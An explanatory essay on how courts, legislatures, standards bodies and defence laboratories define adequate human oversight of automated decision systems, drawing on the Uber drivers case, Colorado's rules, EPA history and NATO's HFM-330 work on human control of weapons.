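# How Government Technical Agencies Define Adequate Human Oversight of AI

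## What is adequate human oversight, and which public bodies define it?

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor a machine's decisions and can correct, stop or refuse them. Many laws and policies now require it, usually specifying that it be "effective", "meaningful" or "appropriate". Legislators seldom explain what these terms require, and much of that work falls to technical bodies inside or close to government, such as defence laboratories, standards agencies and safety regulators.

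In a Dutch case, four drivers sued Uber after losing their accounts. Uber used software that applied dozens of rules to detect fraud by drivers. According to *Uber judgment*, a note on the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, the company told the court that two members of its risk team made the final decision and that internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output. European data-protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person, so much of the case depended on whether the risk team's approval counted as a human decision.

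A lower court had accepted that Uber's reviews of flagged drivers counted as real human involvement. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed and found the reviews to be little more than "a purely symbolic act" (translation from Turner 2023). WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, reports that the risk team worked in Kraków and that the court had no figures on how often the team spoke to a flagged driver before deciding. The court ruled differently for one of the four drivers. Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the judges thought this made real human involvement plausible enough.

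The same company, describing the same procedure, passed once and failed three times. The judges had some guidance from Europe's data-protection authorities, whose guidelines already required human intervention to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). But neither the guidelines nor the legislation specified how much checking is enough.

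### Where the overseer stands, and what for

People often describe oversight by the position of the overseer, the person assigned to monitor the machine and intervene. An overseer *in the loop* approves each action before the machine takes it. An overseer *on the loop* watches the machine act and can abort. Saxton (2026), in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, uses *out of the loop* for cases where nobody has time to step in, while other writers reserve the phrase for machines that act with no human input at all. Saxton, who has worked in defence technology, adds a position before the loop, where people shape the data and the model. Saxton also suspects that "human in the loop" has recently become popular largely because the phrase is comforting.

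Uber's risk team stood squarely in the loop, and it did the company little good. A committee of the UK Parliament generalised the point in September 2026: the presence of a person is not enough, and a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that the system's output has not simply shaped. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds a condition from engineering. The reviewer also needs permission to act on that view, and the practical power to do so in the time available. (Crick is chief scientific adviser at the British department whose digital service publishes the government's AI guidance, and writes in a personal capacity.)

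Whether oversight is adequate also depends on what the overseer is there to do. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) finds three purposes in the literature that bear on fairness. An overseer may catch the machine's errors and biases, give the law somebody to hold responsible, since a machine cannot be liable, or bring empathy to a decision about a person. An examiner could score a police officer who checks the machine's flags on airline passengers for accuracy, because the officer is there to catch errors, but no accuracy score would capture the work of a teacher who finds out that a failing student is caring for younger siblings. Crootof and colleagues, legal scholars whose work Crick summarises, list more roles, including deliberately slowing a process down.

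### When the human role changes nothing

*Nominal control* is a human role that exists on paper but cannot change the outcome. It can arise because the overseer lacks authority, time or relevant knowledge. It can also arise when the overseer has all three but doesn't refuse because of *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

In April 2024, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military had relied heavily in Gaza on target lists from a system called Lavender. Officers reportedly approved its recommendations after about twenty seconds. The military called the figures baseless and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources to aid human analysis. A twenty-second review would not by itself prove automation bias, since a person might confirm one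 simple fact in that time. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, draws a conclusion that holds under either account: a force that uses such recommendations at scale needs a written procedure for how people exercise authority over them, and the procedure must withstand outside review.

Some scholars doubt that better procedures are enough. In a 2022 review of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, Green argued that many assume abilities people do not reliably have. Such policies may do harm by making a flawed system look safe. Corrêa and colleagues list similar objections but still report that, at least from the regulator's point of view, the extra safeguard seems better than none.

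Human oversight can also harm the overseer. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes situations in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders. The term *moral crumple zone* comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Elish's main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing that too much water was flowing, they shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident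 worse. But they acted on false readings from a control room designed by others, in a plant whose managers had tolerated clogging filters for weeks. Press statements from the plant's management, the state governor's office and the federal safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, still led newspapers to report human error as the main cause. Even the presidential commission that identified systemic problems wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor, "except for human failures".

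A finding that oversight was adequate can therefore both clear a system for use and determine in advance who will be held responsible for a failure. If an agency sets the standard too low, the public is less protected than it expects, and the overseer takes more blame than the job's actual powers justify.

### Four decisions inside a finding of adequacy

"Adequate" sounds like one judgement, but whoever reaches it has made at least four decisions:

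- the *criterion*, the feature that oversight is judged by, such as the time the overseer has to decide;
- the *threshold*, the amount of that feature that counts as enough;
- the *test*, the way of finding out whether a given arrangement reaches the threshold;
- the *exception*, and who has the power to grant it.

The US state of Colorado has a law on automated decision-making that gives people rights when a tool "materially influences" a decision about, for example, their job or loan. The more a person really decided, the less the tool influenced the outcome, so the state's Attorney General recently had to define real human decision-making publicly to establish when the law applies. The draft of August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), rests on a statutory power to clarify and implement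 the law. The Attorney General adopted a revised version on 19 November 2026.

Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, reports that the criteria in Colorado's adopted rules are whether the person deciding reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output, had the time reasonably necessary to do so, had the authority to make an independent review, and knew the subject. Sterz and colleagues (2024) give a related list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, where they hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met. The first is *causal power*, the ability to affect the system or its results. The second is *epistemic access*, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains as sufficient knowledge of the system, its state, the possible interventions and their consequences. The third is *self-control*,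 the ability to act purposefully and keep attention on the task. The fourth is *fitting intentions*, because an overseer who is unwilling to make the effort to prevent a harm is ineffective regardless of power and information. Colorado's authority requirement resembles causal power, and its requirements on information and expertise resemble epistemic access. The Colorado list has no obvious counterpart to fitting intentions, perhaps because an employer would struggle to document them.

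Agreement on criteria doesn't settle how much oversight is enough. Sterz and colleagues concede that "sufficient" remains vague in their definitions, and that the same oversight might be effective in one setting but not in another. Colorado's August draft offered two alternative standards with overlapping factors, and Byte Back (2026), a law blog, judged that they differed mainly in how demanding they were. Colorado and California also set different thresholds for which tools their rules cover. CCIA (2026), a technology-industry association, complained that Colorado's law reaches any output that is more than a trivial factor in a decision, while California's rules apply only where technology is used to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. It asked Colorado to narrow its definition, which would exempt more tools. Both regimes start on 1 January 2027, with what Zweifel-Keegan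 (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls "vastly different thresholds".

Sometimes nobody has set a threshold for adequate oversight. The Cove's article describes a commander who has ninety seconds to approve a strike on a target recommended by an ally's AI system. The legal officer gets thirty of those seconds. Published Australian doctrine does not settle what standard applies to that commander. The allied policies that the article compares are no more exact. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement".

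If the tool ranked or scored a candidate and the employer looked at the result, Colorado law presumes that the result mattered, and the employer has to produce evidence that it didn't. In an example from the rules that Staney relays, a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees the AI scores can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of that review, but a manager who hires the top name on the list without looking at anything else cannot. Proof that the employer has sometimes decided against the tool's output also helps. Colorado's test therefore relies on records. A laboratory might instead plant wrong recommendations and count how many the overseer catches, and the two methods could easily give different results for the same recruiter.

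A rejected candidate may ask for a human review of the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Exceptions like this deserve as much attention as thresholds, because a strict rule that is easy to avoid may bind hardly anyone. The August draft listed factors for judging what is reasonable, according to Ogletree, an employment law firm. The employer will presumably make that judgement first, and only the Attorney General can challenge it, because the law gives individuals no new right to sue. Even that check is missing for now, because a court has put enforcement on hold while it hears a challenge from the AI company xAI.

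### The bodies that decide

In Colorado, one official made most of these decisions, but more often several bodies share them. In the EU, for example, Article 14 of the AI Act sets out in general terms what overseers of high-risk systems must be able to do and leaves the detail to technical standards. Courts are also involved, but usually late. The Uber drivers had lost their income before any judge looked at the risk team. The technical bodies that act earlier fall into eight rough categories.

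| Kind of body | What it does | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Defence laboratory (UK Defence Science and Technology Laboratory) | Researches military systems and advises on their use | The defence ministry that buys and uses the systems |
| Standards agency (US National Institute of Standards and Technology) | Develops measurement methods and guidance, mostly voluntary | A government department |
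| Private standards committee working for government (the joint AI committee of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC) | Drafts technical standards to support a law | Its parent organisations and their national members; the government decides whether to give the standard legal effect |
| AI security institute (UK AI Security Institute) | Tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Ministers |
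| Operational tester (US Director of Operational Test and Evaluation) | Oversees trials of weapons under realistic conditions | The head of the defence department, with reports to the legislature |
| Safety regulator (US Federal Aviation Administration) | Approves products or operations and can withhold approval | A minister or the legislature, depending on the country |
| Accident investigator (US National Transportation Safety Board) | Establishes causes and recommends changes, usually without power to impose them | In the US, an independent board that reports to Congress |
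| Government science service (the European Commission's Joint Research Centre) | Supplies research and advice to policymakers | The executive that it advises |

Most of these are *in-house technical bodies*, meaning they belong to the government that uses, promotes or regulates the technology. This raises a concern about their independence. Colorado's August draft addresses the same concern for individual reviewers. It says that, where feasible, the person who reviews a contested decision should be neither the person who made it nor that person's subordinate. An *independent body* is therefore one whose budget, appointments and right to publish do not depend on those whose systems it judges.

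In practice, an agency's mission and its access to data also matter. An agency that must promote a technology as well as judge it has a reason to be lenient, which budget rules can't remove. Formal independence also achieves little without access to data. Uber tried to withhold information about its anti-fraud process as a trade secret, and the drivers needed a court to overcome the refusal. The UK parliamentary committee evidently saw a similar weakness in the AI Security Institute's position. Crick reports that it recommended giving the institute statutory powers, requiring developers to submit powerful models for evaluation, and creating a separate, independent oversight body, though these remain recommendations.

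A body can have one of these components without the others. A defence laboratory may see classified trial results that no university could obtain, but need its ministry's permission to publish anything about them. A university group can publish what it likes, but may never have had access to the systems it writes about. Formal separation from industry doesn't guarantee candour either. By Elish's account, the regulator joined the plant's management in hiding the extent of the damage from the public in the days and weeks after the Three Mile Island accident.

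In-house bodies may set looser standards than independent or academic ones because their own governments want the systems in service. But they may also be stricter, since an agency that will be blamed for a disaster may be cautious, and one that knows a system's faults from the inside may ask harder questions than an outsider would think of. A body can be strict in one of the four decisions and lax in another, for example by adopting a long list of criteria but setting a low threshold for each and granting exceptions freely. Any comparison of state technical bodies with independent ones therefore needs to consider the criterion, the threshold, the test and the exception separately.

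## How does a vague legal word become a test that a system can pass or fail?

In Colorado, a rejected applicant can request a "meaningful" human review, a term the Colorado General Assembly tried to explain in *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The reviewer must have training and the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence available, know enough about the tool to understand its limitations and the main factors behind its output, and not "default to the system output".

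The definition contains no numerical limits, such as a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of errors that reviewers may miss. Any such limits will have to come from somebody other than the legislature. A reviewer's agreement rate alone doesn't show whether they are deferring to the tool, because a reviewer who agrees with it in 97 cases out of 100 may be deferring, or the tool may be right 97 times.

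### From the word to the verdict

A vague legal word usually becomes a pass or fail result in five stages: a politician's word, a research definition, a written requirement, a test and a verdict. Real cases skip stages or return to earlier ones. Different people control each stage, and any of them can change whether a system passes.

Legislators can replace the legal word. Colorado passed an AI act in 2024 that regulated "high-risk" systems. In May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the state replaced that act with the present law, which uses the phrase "materially influence". Firms that had prepared for the earlier wording had to start again.

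Researchers then try to define the word. *Meaningful human control*, roughly control that is more than nominal, began as a phrase in the political debate on autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions: the system must respond to human reasons and intentions (*tracking*), and at least one person must be able to control the system and bear moral responsibility for what it does (*tracing*). *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes how transport researchers turned the tracing condition into a score for automated vehicles by rating how far each person involved can exert meaningful control.

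Whoever writes the definition also chooses whose control counts. One framework for weapons focuses on the operator, and Calvert objects that it leaves out the many other people who influence what a weapon does. The objection is reasonable, but if an agency adopted a broader definition, a car might score well because its designers were careful, even if its driver was half asleep.

An official or a committee writes the requirement. Colorado's legislators did not mention time in their definition of meaningful review, but the Attorney General included it in the rules on what counts as a human decision. Developers who sell a tool also help shape the requirement, because they must give their customers instructions for meaningful human review where such review applies. Some drafters, particularly in defence, leave the number blank for each project to fill in.

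The tester decides what counts as evidence. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act into a catalogue of checks, divided into *controls*, which examine processes and documents, and *tests*, which measure how a system behaves. For technical robustness, five of the seven checks are tests, such as deliberately injecting faults. For human oversight, all seven are controls. An assessor confirms, for example, that an operator can take over at any time and that tamper-evident logs exist, but never measures how many errors the operator catches. The paper does not present the catalogue as exhaustive, but an assessor who relied on it might well have passed Uber's risk team.

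A regulator, a buyer or a judge decides whether a system passes, and a judge can also reject the agency's reading of the word. *Serviceable Truths* (Jasanoff, 2015) explains that under the US Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, courts had to accept an agency's permissible reading of a silent or ambiguous statute. The Court overruled that doctrine in 2024, so federal judges now decide for themselves what an ambiguous word means, although Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term.

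### Why politicians leave the number to others

Legislators sometimes set thresholds themselves, as with alcohol limits for drivers, but they rarely do so for human oversight, partly because of the expertise required. Colorado's legislature found that the notices firms send after an adverse decision may need different content in different fields, so it asked the Attorney General to take account of each sector's practice. It ordered rules on human review by 1 January 2027 without giving this explanation, but the same reasoning applies. A minute may be enough to check an income figure on a loan application but far too little to check a medical scan.

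FastDemocracy's legislative tracker, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), shows that Colorado's bill went from introduction to signature in two weeks, which was too little time for anyone to run a proper study of reviewers.

A vague word also makes agreement easier. Employers and consumer groups can both support "meaningful" review, but a minimum of ten minutes per applicant would probably divide them. The history of "meaningful human control" fits this explanation. Calvert reports a consensus that autonomous systems should be under such control, but also a growing range of interpretations. Some scholars have criticised the continued use of a phrase with no agreed meaning.

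The least flattering motive is avoiding blame. *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (Jasanoff, 1992) recounts political scientist R. Shep Melnick's charge against the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency maintained, despite the evidence, that air pollutants had thresholds below which they did no harm. Melnick argued that this let the EPA present its standards as the work of technical experts, while the uncertainty of the task spared its political leaders responsibility for the economic and social consequences.

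Experts can refuse the blame. In *When Boundary Organisations Fail*, a study of scientific advice around the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, Brandmayr (2020) observes that when such advice precedes a bad outcome, scientists deny responsibility by distancing themselves from policymaking, which victims then dispute. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the minister behind a given law wanted expert judgement or protection from blame, because the clause would be much the same in either case.

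### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much the later stages can matter. A machine issues 120 recommendations an hour, and 5% of them are wrong. A careful check takes the overseer 60 seconds and catches 80% of the errors among the recommendations checked. The overseer therefore has time to check only half the recommendations, which on average contain three of the six errors made each hour. The overseer catches an average of 2.4 errors an hour and misses the other 3.6.

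In general:

**missed errors per hour = N × e × (1 − c × d)**

Here *N* is the number of recommendations per hour, *e* the share that are wrong, *c* the share that the overseer has time to check, and *d* the share of errors that a check catches. If a check takes *t* seconds, then *c* is 3,600 ÷ (*N* × *t*), up to a maximum of 1. The formula assumes that the overseer does nothing else, picks cases to check at random, corrects every error found and never changes a right answer.

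Suppose an agency has to define "effective" oversight and is considering three rules: a person must be able to intervene, the person must have enough time to check each case carefully, or at most two errors an hour may get through.

| Arrangement | Errors missed per hour | A person can intervene | Enough time for each case | At most two missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 an hour, careful checks | 3.6 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
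| 80 an hour, careful checks | 1.6 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 60 an hour, careful checks | 0.6 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 60 an hour, automation bias | 2.1 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

In the last row, the overseer has a full minute for every case but has come to trust the machine, and catches only 30% of its errors. More time would not obviously help. At 120 cases an hour, by contrast, even a perfect overseer would exceed the two-error limit, because three of the six errors would go unchecked.

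The rules about intervention and time are *design rules*, which prescribe how people must set up an arrangement. The limit on missed errors is an *outcome rule*, which restricts the resulting harm or error. Neither type is always stricter. At 80 an hour, the machine fails the time rule but passes the outcome rule. The reverse happens at 60 an hour with a biased overseer.

Design rules are popular with inspectors because compliance is easy to check. An inspector can confirm from a rota and a manual that each case gets a minute. Missed errors are harder to count because nobody noticed them at the time, so the inspector has to plant errors or audit old decisions.

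The limit of two is also less strict than it looks. At 60 recommendations an hour the machine makes three errors, so an overseer who misses two out of every three would still pass. Which overseer does better also depends on the unit. The biased overseer at 60 an hour misses fewer errors per hour than the careful one at 120 (2.1 against 3.6), but leaves a larger share of all recommendations wrong after review (3.5% against 3%).

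The arithmetic doesn't determine the limit of two missed errors an hour, which may be needlessly strict if an error delays a parcel and intolerable if it denies a patient treatment. Slowing the machine down also harms anyone waiting for its recommendations. Whoever sets the limit decides how much harm other people must accept. An agency that picks the time rule makes the same kind of decision without stating a figure, because it accepts however many errors a person with enough time still misses.

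The EPA found it awkward to state a figure for safe exposure. The Clean Air Act of 1970 demanded "an ample margin of safety", which is an outcome rule, but the agency did not accept that any exposure to vinyl chloride, a carcinogen used in making plastics, was safe. So in 1976 and again in 1985 it tried something closer to a design rule and told factories to use the best available technology. Each time, as Jasanoff relates, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued and forced the agency back to defining safety. The programme almost stopped. In 1990 Congress gave up on the outcome rule and required the "maximum achievable control technology" for 189 pollutants. Over those fourteen years, the agency, an environmental group, the courts and Congress had each changed the rule for the same chemical or forced a change in it.

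### Which parts science can settle

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg, then head of the US government's Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory, used the term *trans-scientific* for questions that can be asked of science but that science cannot answer. Some cannot be answered because the experiment would be too big. For example, extrapolation from high doses suggested that radiation at about the permitted yearly level would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent, but confirming this directly at 95% confidence would have required about eight billion mice.

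Tests of human oversight face a version of the mouse problem. If errors were as common as in the worked example, a laboratory could measure an overseer's catch rate in a few days. An agency that wants 95% confidence that the overseer misses fewer than one error in a hundred would need to see the overseer catch about 300 errors in a row. If the machine makes 60 recommendations an hour and errs once in 10,000, it would take 50,000 hours to make that many errors, or about 25 years of full-time work. The laboratory could plant extra errors, but an overseer who sees an error every few minutes may well be more alert than one who sees an error once a month.

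Weinberg also thought that people vary too much for precise prediction. Social scientists can estimate how a large group will behave on average, but not what a particular person will do. An 80% catch rate is such an average, so it might support a rule for a whole workforce, but an agency could not use it to promise that a tired overseer will catch a particular error.

Questions of value differ from both, because no experiment, however large, could settle them. One such question is how many missed errors society should tolerate. A reply to Weinberg in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, called for a clearer distinction between what science can never answer and what it cannot answer yet. The distinction is useful for oversight because a more realistic simulator might one day deal with the problem of rare errors, but no simulator will show whether the limit should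 be two.

Better technology can make such a dispute less important, though. Weinberg's example was the argument over radioactive emissions from nuclear plants, which cooled once engineers could build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of the original limit. If the machine's error rate fell from 5% to 1%, the overseer at 120 an hour would miss about 0.7 errors instead of 3.6, and few people would care whether the limit was two or three. (The overseer might also start to trust the machine more. Even at a 30% catch rate, however, only about one error an hour would pass.)

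Weinberg said scientists had a duty to make clear where science ends, and he recommended politics and adversarial hearings for the questions that science could not settle. He admitted that the border was hard to find and that experts with a position to protect were reluctant to point it out.

### Who draws the line

Jasanoff, who studies the relations between science, law and government, examined scientific advisers at the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration in *The Fifth Branch* (1990). Jasanoff later summarised the main finding in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*. Advisers and officials create the boundary between science and policy as they give and take advice, and it does not exist beforehand.

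The EPA's rules of thumb for identifying carcinogens are a good example. The pesticide manufacturer Velsicol asked the agency to send them to the National Academy of Sciences for peer review. The agency stressed that the rules were policy, which does not need peer review. Yet in the proceedings over Velsicol's own products, it asked the judge to accept the same rules as facts, which would have spared it from proving them.

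The same could happen with a minimum review time. Suppose studies found that people catch 80% of errors in one minute and 90% in two. Another laboratory could check those findings. But an agency that sets the minimum at one minute has also decided that catching the extra errors is not worth the extra minute. Most readers will mistake that decision for a finding if the agency publishes the rule under the heading "human factors data", but if it calls the rule "policy", it may never have to show the data.

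The EPA expanded its principles from seven in 1972 to seventeen by 1975, and by 1985 a White House office had drawn up thirty-one. Jasanoff argues that each attempt to spell out the reasoning exposed more assumptions for opponents to attack. The agency had more success when it asked outside scientists to review its work. Their approval made its risk assessments look more scientific, even when the reviewers acknowledged that their work involved policy and subjective values. An agency that wants its oversight thresholds to look objective could use an expert panel in the same way.

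This history also counts against Weinberg's faith in adversarial hearings, which were supposed to make experts more honest about the limits of their knowledge. At the EPA, the hearings often made the agency one of the opposing sides, so its science looked like advocacy.

Thresholds are only partly political. Once the inputs in the worked example are fixed, 3.6 errors pass, whoever is in government. Weinberg's categories still help separate the catch rate, which a laboratory can measure, from the limit, which it cannot. Jasanoff adds a reason to examine who separated them and what they gained by doing so. For such cases, Jasanoff proposes the standard of *serviceable truth*: knowledge that is scientifically acceptable and good enough for a reasoned decision, and that also assures the people at risk that nobody has sacrificed their interests to an impossible demand for certainty. An agency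 would come closer to this standard by publishing the measured catch rate, the limit it chose and its reasons for choosing it separately.

### How voluntary guidance gains force

A threshold can gain legal weight even if it didn't start as a word in legislation. Technical bodies publish a lot of voluntary guidance, some of which later becomes risky to ignore.

Suppose a voluntary guide recommends one minute of human review per case. A public hospital can make this a procurement requirement, so that only suppliers whose systems allow a minute of review may bid. The contract then binds the winning supplier to the requirement, and the supplier may demand the same from its subcontractors. If a patient sues after a missed error, the patient's lawyer can use the guide as evidence of the *standard of care*, meaning what a reasonably careful hospital would have done. The court does not have to accept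 the guide as the standard, but a hospital that gave its reviewers ten seconds will need a good reason for doing so.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary guidance in January 2023. According to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the framework had appeared within 18 months in executive orders, state AI laws and federal procurement requirements. The article predicts that NIST's work on AI agents will follow the same course, and that plaintiffs' lawyers will cite it in negligence cases. The evidence for courts is weaker than the evidence for procurement and statutes, since the article names no judgment that relied on NIST's guidance. One of its statutory examples is Colorado's 2024 act, which the state replaced less than three months after the article cited it in February 2026.

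Since 1 January 2026, the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) has given a defence to a company that discovers its own violation of the state's AI law through an internal review and "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the agency's AI Risk Management Framework. The defence can spare the company a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation it cannot cure. Because the law refers to the "most recent version", NIST can change what a company must do to keep the defence by revising the profile, without a vote by Texas legislators. European law gives certain technical standards a stronger effect, a presumption of conformity.

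The Texan defence has limited reach because the law mostly forbids deliberate misuse, such as building a system to incite self-harm, and places no general duty on companies to have people oversee their AI. Oversight is relevant mainly when the Attorney General investigates a complaint and may ask a company that uses an AI system to describe its oversight process. The law also weakens NIST's control over the defence by accepting any other nationally or internationally recognised risk framework in place of the profile, so a company that dislikes a revision to the profile can look for another framework.

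## How do defence laboratories define human control?

In 2019 Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, of the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), wrote a paper on human control of AI for a NATO workshop. They distinguished two reasons for wanting control. *Meaningful human control* serves to meet legal and ethical obligations, while *effective human control* serves to make the system perform well and achieve a military effect. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* (Boardman and McNeish, 2024) restates this distinction.

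The military and legal reasons for human control can conflict. If a naval officer must approve every shot, there is a clear record of who decided, but the delay may lose the ship. A gun that fires automatically at anything fast may save the ship but kill a fishing crew. Boardman and Butcher still used one description of control for both reasons, "the ability to make timely, informed choices" that influence AI-based systems and enable "the best possible operational outcomes". That wording favours the military reason over the legal one, unless "outcomes" includes what happens to the fishing crew.

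### From Dstl to NATO

The paper came out of HFM-ET-178, a NATO exploratory team. HFM is the Human Factors and Medicine panel of NATO's Science and Technology Organization, through which member and partner countries pool defence research. A workshop, HFM-322, and a four-year research group, HFM-330, continued the work.

*Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control over AI based systems* (Van Diggelen, 2019) lists six bodies in the exploratory team: Dstl, NASA, the US Air Force Research Laboratory, the Dutch research organisation TNO, Germany's Fraunhofer institutes and the Swedish Defence Research Agency. All six also sent people to HFM-330. Boardman and McNeish thank fifteen members of that group by name. Eight came from those six bodies, three from the German armed forces' university in Munich, and one each from Cranfield University, a French university laboratory,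 an Australian defence research centre and the American firm SIFT.

Nobody on the list came from a humanitarian organisation or a campaign group. But the panel specialises in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, so its members have a professional reason to care whether the person in the system can do the job.

HFM-330 adopted a new working description, under which people have control if they have "the ability to make informed choices in sufficient time" to influence an AI-based system, either to enable a desired effect on the environment or to prevent an undesired one, whether immediate or future. The definition in Van Diggelen's 2019 slides begins with the same words, so the description is probably older than the group.

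Under this version, an officer who stops the gun from hitting a fishing boat is exercising control even if the mission gains nothing. That is an improvement on "the best possible operational outcomes". But in practice, the force that uses the weapon will still decide which effects are undesired. "Influence" is also weaker than "decide". Van Diggelen's slides set out a stricter view, that people should control individual attacks and not only overall operations. The working description does not require this.

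### Six dimensions aboard a warship

The exploratory team divided human control into six dimensions, and HFM-330 built on them. Another scenario in van Diggelen's slides illustrates these dimensions. Several small craft are approaching a warship. Some are probably fishing boats, one is fast and probably an attack craft, and another contact is probably a drone.

Suppose the ship has an AI system that labels each contact as hostile or harmless and recommends targets for a gun. An officer must approve each target before the gun fires. The system and its figures are hypothetical, but the table uses the dimensions Boardman and McNeish describe.

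| Dimension | What it covers | On the warship |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | How many of the possible courses of action are open to the user | The officer can warn the boat, turn the ship or hold fire, as well as approve the target |
| Ability to affect the system | The functions that let the user change its behaviour, live or in advance | The officer can cancel an attack, or mark an area into which the gun may not fire |
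| Time | Whether the user has long enough to take in information, decide and act | The officer can finish checking a boat before it comes too close |
| Understanding of the situation | How accurately the user understands what is going on | The officer knows that a fishing fleet works in these waters at dawn |
| Understanding of the system | Whether the user knows the system's state, how good its information is and why it recommends something | The officer knows that the "hostile" label rests on speed and heading alone, because the camera is blocked |
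| Ability to predict | How well the user can foresee the system's behaviour in different circumstances | The officer expects more false alarms in heavy rain |

Time is the easiest of the six to quantify. Suppose attacking boats travel at 40 knots, the ship detects them at four nautical miles, and the officer must decide before they are within one. The boats cover those three miles in 270 seconds. If eight approach together, one officer has about 34 seconds for each.

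The dimensions also affect one another. An extra camera view would improve the officer's understanding, but studying it for five seconds per boat would take 40 of the 270 seconds with eight boats. Boardman and McNeish stress that each dimension is a matter of degree and that control can change. The same officer may have plenty of control over two boats in clear weather and very little over eight in the rain.

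Some threats leave no time for human approval. A missile that appears ten miles away and flies at 600 knots arrives in a minute. Boardman and McNeish accept that live supervision is sometimes impossible or even undesirable, for example because an enemy is jamming communications or because there are more machines than people can watch. People may then have to exercise control beforehand, as when an officer allows automatic fire for one hour, in one sector, against objects above a certain speed.

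This *prior control* counts as meaningful only if people have allowed for the moral, ethical and legal situations that could arise, which is a demanding condition. Suppose a civilian speedboat flees from the attackers straight towards the warship. If nobody considered this possibility when setting the sector and the speed, it is hard to see how the officer's earlier decision controlled the shot. Whether an agency enforces this condition probably matters more than whether it classes the officer as in the loop or on the loop.

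All six dimensions describe what the officer is *able* to do. The four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues also include self-control and fitting intentions. An officer who has time, information and authority but approves every target out of habit could score well on all six dimensions. Boardman and McNeish address misplaced trust elsewhere by calling for interfaces that help users judge how far to rely on a system. The six dimensions do not cover misplaced trust, so a project that worked only from that list could overlook automation bias.

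### Requirements with blanks

HFM-330 tried to make the dimensions usable in contracts. It drafted example requirements for what a system "SHALL" do (the word engineers use for an obligation). The one on time reads, in part, "Provide [sufficient time] for an appropriately trained human(s)" to understand the situation and the system's state, predict its behaviour, make informed decisions and carry them out. Other requirements call for "[sufficient functionality]" and "[sufficiently accurate]" understanding.

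The brackets mark where each project must do its own analysis and insert something measurable, with an acceptance test. Boardman and McNeish expect many of these tests to involve users in live or simulated conditions. In a footnote, they define a requirement as a statement that is, among other things, unambiguous and testable or measurable. By that definition, most of the examples are not requirements until someone fills in the brackets.

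Suppose the warship project tests trained officers in a simulator, and half of their checks take less than 30 seconds while 95% take less than 60. Officers on the ship have 34 seconds to check each boat. The system passes if the project defines "sufficient time" as enough for a typical check, but fails if the definition requires enough time for nearly all checks.

The project team could also change the scenario. With four attacking boats instead of eight, the officer has 67 seconds for each, and the system passes either way. An engineer can measure how long a check takes, but the number of boats to plan for is a judgement about the enemy and how much risk to accept. The customer, which wants the system in service, makes that judgement.

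A project that uses the template must consider all six dimensions, so it can't approve a system just because the system has a stop button. The time requirement covers the whole sequence from understanding to action, not just the second it takes to press "approve". Two requirements have no blank to fill in, so an inspector could check them without waiting for a number. Users must be able to constrain the system's effects, for instance by time, place or permitted behaviour, though one kind of constraint may be enough. The people who field and operate the system must also have somewhere suitable to train.

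A finding of adequacy requires four decisions. The laboratories supplied the criteria, suggested a type of test, and left the threshold to the project. The template has no rule for exceptions, which is reasonable for a set of examples but leaves an important gap for the customer to fill.

The blanks are reasonable because thirty seconds may be ample time to check one boat but far too short to check a list of suspected fighters in a city. Boardman and McNeish conclude that no single approach will suit all defence applications, and they call for significant further work on methods. They also leave two problems open. Control over each system may disappear when several systems interact, and a force may have to reassess control quickly during an operation.

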